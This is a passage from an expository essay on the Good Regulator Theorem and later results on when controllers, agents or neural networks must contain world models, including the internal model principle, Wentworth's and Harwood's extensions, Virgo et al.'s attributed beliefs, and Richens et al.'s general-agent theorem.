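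The paper's assumptions exclude this vehicle too. Its sensors measure only the brightness at two points, which is far from the full state of its surroundings. Its movement changes what they measure next, so the probabilities of the states depend on the policy. Nothing in its design minimizes the entropy of the outcome, either.

Such cases still matter for the claim about brains, because animals resemble these robots more than they resemble the regulator in the proof. Bishop and Nasuto describe the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer's example of a walking ant. The ant's controller can be simple, even though its gait seems to require a sophisticated one, because the mechanics of its body and its contact with the ground produce much of the movement. It would therefore be a mistake to infer an elaborate inner model from the ant's behaviour.

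### Later uses of the theorem

The theorem has long figured in theories of the mind, partly through the free energy principle. According to this principle, living things persist by keeping their "surprise" low, where surprise measures how improbable their sensory states are. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low too. Averaged over time, surprise is an entropy, so the principle resembles Conant and Ashby's criterion. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that an organism will therefore become a model of its environment, and call this "entirely consistent" with the Good Regulator Theorem.

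In their view, an organism is itself a model of its surroundings, because its whole body comes to embody regularities of the place where it lives. It does not have to build an internal representation of them. In their example, one can regard a fish's physiology as a model of the fluid dynamics of the water around it. This avoids inferring inner structure from behaviour, but it also means that the model need not be in the brain, so the argument offers little support for a theoretical neurology. The argument also rests on the free energy principle, so its agreement with the 1970 theorem adds no evidence for either.

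A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes a bolder use of the theorem by Frith and Metzinger. They treat a person who tries to avoid punishment as trying to regulate society's behaviour, and conclude that the person must internalise a model of society's preferences. The commenter finds the argument plausible but doubts that the mathematics is very relevant to it. The doubt is justified, because the theorem requires a system that does not respond to what the regulator does, and a society does respond to what its members do.

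Li and colleagues discuss the theorem while trying to define a "world model" in a neural network. They call its spirit inspirational, but do not find it immediately useful for neural networks, partly because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". They define a network as containing a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, turns its internal activity into a simplified state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input data. This condition deals with Wentworth's complaint, since a regulator that receives the state and copies it already has the "model" in its input.

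Bishop and Nasuto reject an argument about machine consciousness that relies on the theorem. According to this argument, any system that can regulate its environment well must contain an internal model, and containing one is enough for some form of cognition or experience. They reply that the theorem gives a necessary condition for regulation, not a sufficient condition for consciousness. For example, a thermostat meets the condition for regulation, but nobody concludes that it is conscious.

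Their reply is sound, but they concede too much. Bishop and Nasuto grant "entirely" that regulation requires internal models, and they state the theorem as requiring a good regulator to *contain* a model. Conant and Ashby wrote that it must *be* one, and proved only that its actions are a function of the system's state. The theorem therefore does not show that a regulator has any model inside it, so the argument for machine consciousness fails a step earlier than Bishop and Nasuto suggest.

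## What extra assumptions would make a model necessary?

Conant and Ashby's assumptions imply only a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions. Later authors have tried to derive something closer to a model, either by giving the regulator a harder task or by redefining "model".

### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

In control engineering, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved a result of this kind in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. They studied linear systems, in which effects add up and stay in proportion to their causes, and required the controller to hold the error at zero even if the system's parameters change slightly. They showed that such a controller must use feedback from the variable it regulates and must contain a model of the dynamics of the outside signals it has to follow or cancel. They called this the internal model principle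 and returned to it in *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976).

A heated room shows what "model" means here. Suppose the room steadily loses 2 kilowatts of heat, and the controller supplies 1 kilowatt for every degree by which the room is too cold. The temperature settles when the heat supplied equals the heat lost, which happens 2 degrees below the setting. A stronger response makes this error smaller but never removes it. Now suppose that at each step the controller instead adjusts its previous power in proportion to the error:

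new power = old power + c × error.

The power can settle only when the error is zero, and then stays at 2 kilowatts. A constant heat loss follows the rule "next value = present value", and so does the controller's power once the error is zero. This shared rule is the internal model, and engineers call the part of the controller that supplies it an integrator. To cancel a disturbance that varies as a sine wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

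The controller has to copy the source of the disturbance, but not the room. It needs this copy only because the error must be exactly zero and stay there when conditions change. A designer who knew the room always lost heat at 2 kilowatts could set the heater to that figure, but the error would return as soon as someone opened a window. As Ruffini points out, a simple on/off thermostat has no integrator, and the room temperature cycles within a band instead of settling at the chosen value. The thermostat is consistent with the principle, which doesn't apply to regulators that are allowed a small error.

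Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that uses only sets and functions, which makes the reason for the principle easier to see. A controller driven by error receives no signal from outside while the error is zero. If the outside signal keeps changing and the error stays at zero, the controller must produce the right changes by itself, so its states must follow the same pattern as the signal. Wonham also assumes that the controller's successive states are enough to tell the states of the outside world apart. The correspondence is then one-to-one and preserves how the states change over time, so it is an isomorphism in the usual sense, which Conant and Ashby did not prove of their mapping.

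### A regulator that sees only a clue

The internal model principle concerns signals that unfold over time. Wentworth and Harwood kept Conant and Ashby's single decision, but their regulator observes only X, a clue to the system's state S, rather than the system itself. The posterior P(S|X), the probability of each state given X, describes what X reveals about S.

Wentworth first considered a regulator that maximises expected utility. It can choose the best action for each clue separately, and it faces the same choice when two clues give the same posterior. If it has no needless variation in its behaviour, it will therefore act the same way on both. He was not sure whether this also held for a regulator that minimises entropy, whose choices for different clues affect one another.

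Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the action of the simplest optimal regulator depends only on the posterior P(S|X). Suppose that two clues have the same posterior but the regulator answers one with r1 and the other with r2. The outcome probabilities are the same as if it had received a single clue and chosen between r1 and r2 at random. If the two actions lead to different outcome probabilities, the regulator could lower the entropy of the outcome by always using one of them, because entropy is concave. If they lead to the same probabilities, using both is unnecessary complexity of the kind that Conant and Ashby exclude.

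The regulator therefore no longer needs full information, but it may still ignore most or all of the posterior. Suppose that four weather reports, A, B, C and D, give probabilities of rain of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and that the regulator can buy a ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 if it rains. Its expected profit is the probability of rain minus 0.5, so it should buy after A, B and C but not after D. It must treat A and B alike, but it has no reason to distinguish them from C.

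### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth's main theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives the regulator such a reason. The regulator first receives X and stores a summary of it, M. A second input, Y, then sets the task, and the regulator must choose its action using only M and Y. It must maximise expected utility for every possible Y while storing as little information in M as this allows.

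In the weather example, X is the report, Y is the ticket price, and M is a label the regulator writes down before it learns the price. If 0.5 is the only possible price, two labels are enough, one shared by A, B and C and another for D. If the price may be 0.5 or 0.75, the regulator needs three labels.

| Report | Probability of rain | At price 0.5 | At price 0.75 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | buy | buy | 1 |
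| B | 0.9 | buy | buy | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | buy | don't buy | 2 |
| D | 0.2 | don't buy | don't buy | 3 |

A regulator that gave A and C the same label would have to take the same action after both at a price of 0.75, and that action would be wrong for one of them. Giving A and B different labels would be wasteful, because the same action is right for both at every price. If the four reports are equally likely, storing the report takes 2 bits, while storing its label takes 1.5 bits on average.

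The general proof has the same two halves. If two observations have the same posterior, the same actions are best for every Y, so the smallest possible M does not distinguish them. For observations with different posteriors, Wentworth assumes a "sufficiently rich set of games", meaning that at least one Y calls for different actions. M must then distinguish them, since the regulator has no other record of X. It follows that

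M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

A "model" is now a stored summary that corresponds one-to-one with the posterior. This is a much better use of the word than Conant and Ashby's, because the summary is inside the regulator and retains what the observation revealed about the system. A stone on the floor of the control tower no longer counts as a model if the tower has to prepare for varied tasks.

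The richness condition is demanding, however. If a fifth report gave a probability of 0.7, the regulator should buy at 0.5 and refuse at 0.75, just as it does after C. It would therefore give the two reports the same label, even though their posteriors differ, and would need to separate them only if it also faced a price between 0.6 and 0.7. Ties can also allow reports with different posteriors to share a label. If the second price were 0.6 instead of 0.75, the regulator would lose nothing by buying at that price after C, so C could share a label with A and B.

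The theorem also doesn't require M to describe how the weather works, or even to contain the number 0.6. Any code that separates the posteriors is enough. The theorem does assume that the regulator has a separate memory with a limit on what it stores, whereas Conant and Ashby hoped to deduce the regulator's form from its success.

Wentworth expects the theorem to apply to most neural networks in practical use, because training also has two stages. X is the training data. M is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which keep some of the information in the data after the data are no longer available. Y is a new input, such as an image to classify, and S is whatever the network has to predict. An animal that draws on its memory in a new situation could be described in much the same way.

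To apply the theorem to a particular network, someone would have to show that these parts match the theorem's variables, that the inputs vary enough for every difference between posteriors to matter, that the network acts optimally, and that its weights store no more than optimal action requires. The last two conditions seem the hardest to meet, because training usually stops short of the best possible performance and large networks can memorise details of their training data that no later task needs.

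Wentworth's proof does not cover nearly optimal regulators, which can ignore large differences in probability. Suppose the two prices are equally likely, the reports are equally likely, and the regulator gives C the same label as D. It now stores only 1 bit and never buys after C. Its average profit falls by one-twelfth, from 0.15 to 0.1375, but it no longer distinguishes a 60% chance of rain from a 20% chance. If memory is expensive, this may even be the better design.

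### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues drop the optimality requirement. Their agent and environment interact in steps, without randomness. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading. The reading and the agent's current state then determine the agent's next state. A "good set" contains the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. It may specify the temperature of a room or of an animal's own body, so the definition covers agents that regulate themselves.

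Let a be the agent's state and e the environment's state. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set K of pairs (a, e) lies inside the good set and is closed, meaning that a pair in K always leads to a pair in K. Once the agent and environment are in K, they never leave the good set.

For a thermostat, let the agent's state be whether the heater is on or off, and let the good set be temperatures from 19 to 21°C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 or below, which switches the heater on, and "hot" at 21 or above, which switches it off. At 20 it reads "medium" and the heater stays as it is. The room then goes from 19 to 20 to 21 with the heater on, and back down with it off. K contains four pairs: (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20).

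An observer can now read K as a list of beliefs. For each agent state a, let B(a) be the set of environment states that K pairs with a. When the heater is on, the observer says the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20, and when it is off, at 20 or 21.

Virgo and colleagues also require these beliefs to change sensibly as readings arrive, but a new belief need only include every state that the old belief and the reading leave open. Suppose the heater is on, so the attributed belief is 19 or 20. One step later the room must be at 20 or 21. A reading of "hot" leaves only 21 and switches the heater off, and B(off) includes 21. A reading of "medium" leaves only 20 and the heater stays on, so the attributed belief is again 19 or 20. This belief still includes 19, which the evidence rules out, but the requirement permits that because it lets an agent forget.

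This always works. If e is in B(a), then (a, e) is in K. Since K is closed, the next pair is also in K, so the environment's new state is in the set that the observer attributes to the agent's new state. Conversely, every consistent system of beliefs defines a closed set, so the two are equivalent. Because K lies inside the good set, the attributed beliefs always imply that the agent is meeting its goal.

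The theorem therefore holds for every good regulator in this sense, including those that cannot observe their whole environment, but some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, that the environment is somewhere in K. K may be complicated, but the doorstop does not change to reflect its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change as clues eliminate suspects. Simple robots may fall in between. Virgo and colleagues conclude that their theorem gives a designer no reason to start by building a model, whereas Conant and Ashby thought theirs did.

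They also conclude that the model depends on the observer as much as on the agent. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, which states are good, and which closed set to use if there are several. A different observer could therefore attribute different beliefs to the same agent, although only some systems of belief fit the way the agent and its environment behave.

This clearly explains what it means to treat a thermostat as having a model, but it weakens the claim that regulators *must* have one. If even a doorstop has a model, we learn very little about brains from the fact that they have one too. The important thing is how much the attributed beliefs vary with the agent's state, and Virgo and colleagues leave a fuller account of that for later work. Their standard of success is also low. Regulation has to work from only one starting point, so a heater that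 is permanently off counts as a good regulator of a room that happens to stay at 20°C.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that an internal model in the control engineers' sense also supports this sort of interpretation. The beliefs then follow the changing environment, but the readings do not affect them. This fits Wonham's explanation, in which a controller with zero error runs by itself.

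### Information shared by two programs

Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs that interact and produce a string of output. The complexity of a string or program is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so a string of a thousand zeros is almost certainly simpler than the results of a thousand coin tosses. Let Δ be the number of bits by which switching on the regulator reduces the output's complexity. R contains a model of W if the shortest description of W is shorter when R is known. The number of bits saved, m, measures how much information W and R share.

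Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable, with each extra bit halving the probability. The probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output with the regulator on, is then at most a constant times 2^(m − Δ). Ruffini takes this to mean that a regulator that greatly simplifies the output very probably shares a lot of information with the world. The result doesn't require a linear system or perfect regulation, and it applies to a single run.

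The conclusion is doubtful, though, because a large Δ can come from a regulator that shares almost no information with the system it regulates. For example, a machine might flash its lights at random, and its regulator might just cut the power. The output becomes far simpler, so Δ may be a million bits. But a few bits are enough to describe the regulator, so it cannot share more than a few bits with the machine. The formula makes this pair extremely improbable because, as Ruffini explains, the probability is based only on the output with the regulator *on*. Judged by that output alone, a dark machine is most likely simple. Anyone who has also seen the lights flashing knows that the machine is complex, and the pair is then not improbable.

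### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) derive a model from an agent's ability to do many things, whereas a power switch can do only one. Like Wentworth, they do not accept a deterministic policy as evidence of a model. In their theorem, a "world model" is a table of approximate transition probabilities, which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

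The extra assumptions concern an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state and never randomises. It can be given any goal that consists of a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

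The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent must try action a in state s ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: reaching s′ at most r times, or reaching it more than r times. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so an optimal agent will choose "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the probability is about 0.3. Similarly, one could find a ticket buyer's probability of rain by raising the price until they stopped buying.

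For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate of a probability p is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075. The estimate improves as the agent becomes able to pursue longer goals. But if the agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on its next step, its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities. As in Wentworth's theorem, the agent needs a model because it must be ready for a variety of tasks, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator has only one task.

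Richens and colleagues say that the agent need not use this model to plan. An enormous table of instructions, one for every goal and history, would meet their conditions. The proof also relies heavily on the assumption of competence, because the goals it uses are close to direct questions about the probabilities. An agent might be good at everyday tasks but bad at these. Their experiment is somewhat reassuring. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and although the agents failed completely at some goals, a simpler version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

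Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. This route to a model therefore does not need Conant and Ashby's ban on randomness. The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the environment's state, and even when it cannot tell any states apart, which Cifuentes admits is odd. It still holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can succeed by moving at random, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an agent that cannot tell any states apart can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities.
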